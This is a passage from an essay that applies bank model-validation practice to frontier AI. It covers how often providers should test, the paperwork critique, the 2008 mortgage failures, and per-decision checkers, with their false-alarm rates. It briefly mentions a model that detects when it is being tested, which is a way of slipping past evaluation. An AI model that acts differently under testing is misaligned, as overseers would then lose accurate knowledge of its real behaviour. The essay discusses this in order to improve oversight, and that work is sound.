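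This is not entirely new to banks, since many lenders rely on the same credit scores. Sharing also has advantages, because a single repair reaches every customer and the provider can afford better tests than any of them could alone. But the provider has to count all its customers' losses when it decides how often to run those tests. In the earlier example of a support chatbot, a harmful change cost the deployer and its customers $20,000 a month, and the best interval between full tests was about six weeks. If the same change affects 1,000 such deployers, it costs $20 million a month. With one such change every ten months and a test that costs $50,000, the provider's best interval is:

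T = √(2 × 50,000 / (0.1 × 20,000,000)) ≈ 0.22 months

That is about a week. So testing by deployers is a poor substitute for testing by the provider, even if every deployer tests as often as its own losses justify.

Deployers can protect themselves with a fallback model from a different provider, as long as they test it too. Addressing the wider risk requires someone with information from many firms. A financial regulator, for example, could ask banks which frontier models their important services depend on and count how many rely on each.

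### Paperwork and the losses of 2008

Some people think bank validation was never worth copying, because it produces documents instead of better models and failed to prevent the losses of 2008.

The criticism that bank model validation is just paperwork has some support. Small banks ran full validations every year because they had misread the guidance, and JPMorgan's reviewers asked for repair plans that nobody completed. The FDIC requires extensive documentation and concedes that developers may not see its value. But it also explains how to tell a real review from a formality, by looking at the problems that independent reviewers found and what managers did about them.

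An AI provider could test its own process more strictly by having a senior manager occasionally and secretly put a known fault into a version due for release, to see whether anyone finds it and stops the launch. A process that existed only on paper would quickly fail this test. If nobody stopped the launch, the manager would withdraw the version.

The 2008 crisis shows that validation was not enough to prevent large losses, but we can't tell from it whether validation helped. The 2011 guidance did not exist yet, but the OCC had issued a bulletin on validation to US national banks in 2000, and some of them, including Citibank and Wachovia, still lost enormous sums on mortgages. Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns and AIG were outside the OCC's supervision, so their losses are not evidence of how well the bulletin worked. Nobody knows how much the national banks would have lost with no validation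 at all.

Mortgage models show one way that competent validation can fail. Many relied on data from decades in which US house prices had hardly ever fallen across the whole country at once. A validator who checked the mathematics and back-tested a model on the same period would have found little wrong, and repeating those checks every month instead of every year would not have helped. The validator needed to ask what would happen if house prices fell everywhere.

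Frontier models may have a similar weakness, since nearly all safety testing assumes that a model behaves in real use roughly as it does in tests. If that assumption is wrong, it could be wrong for every provider and outside evaluator at once. Some of the money for scheduled tests would therefore be better spent testing the assumption itself, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

### Adapting the bank regime or replacing it

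Many risk professionals would keep the bank regime and adjust it. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, a commentary on the trade site Risk.net by a US model risk leader, says that two decades of practice have assumed that the same inputs always produce a stable and repeatable output. Generative AI breaks this assumption, but the commentary still recommends recalibrating the existing standards. That seems reasonable for random variation, which testers can handle by asking more questions.

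*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) goes through each element of the 2011 guidance. It treats prompt design, and the choice between a pretrained model and one with further training, as part of conceptual soundness. Its version of outcomes analysis covers both false answers and answers that are complete and correct but use unacceptable language. *Responsible Innovation* similarly recommends that validation go beyond standard accuracy measures and test for plausible falsehoods, especially when someone is trying to provoke them.

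These adaptations suit a bank that uses a language model for a known task. They would have helped with most of the faults providers have described since 2025, which were ordinary failures of quality or tone. They protect much less against a model that detects when it is being tested, or against harm to people who are not the bank's customers.

Some researchers would let banks use only models whose reasoning people can follow. *Responsible Innovation* objects that many financial tasks need language skills that such models rarely have. The restriction might still make sense for a few decisions, such as refusing a loan, where a simpler model works well and the applicant deserves an explanation.

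A more radical alternative is to check each decision as the system makes it, instead of validating the model periodically. Another Risk.net commentary, *Continuous verification holds key to keeping AI on track*, recommends testing decision by decision. This would catch some sudden faults within minutes, and it suits agents well because a checker can block a payment or a deletion before it happens.

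But the checker will make mistakes too. Suppose it catches 90% of bad decisions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one decision in 1,000 is bad. Out of a million decisions, it will flag 900 bad ones and 9,990 good ones, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false. The company could make the checker less sensitive, but the checker would then miss more bad decisions. The company would have to validate the checker regularly to choose a sensible setting and to notice when new users or a new model have made that setting wrong.
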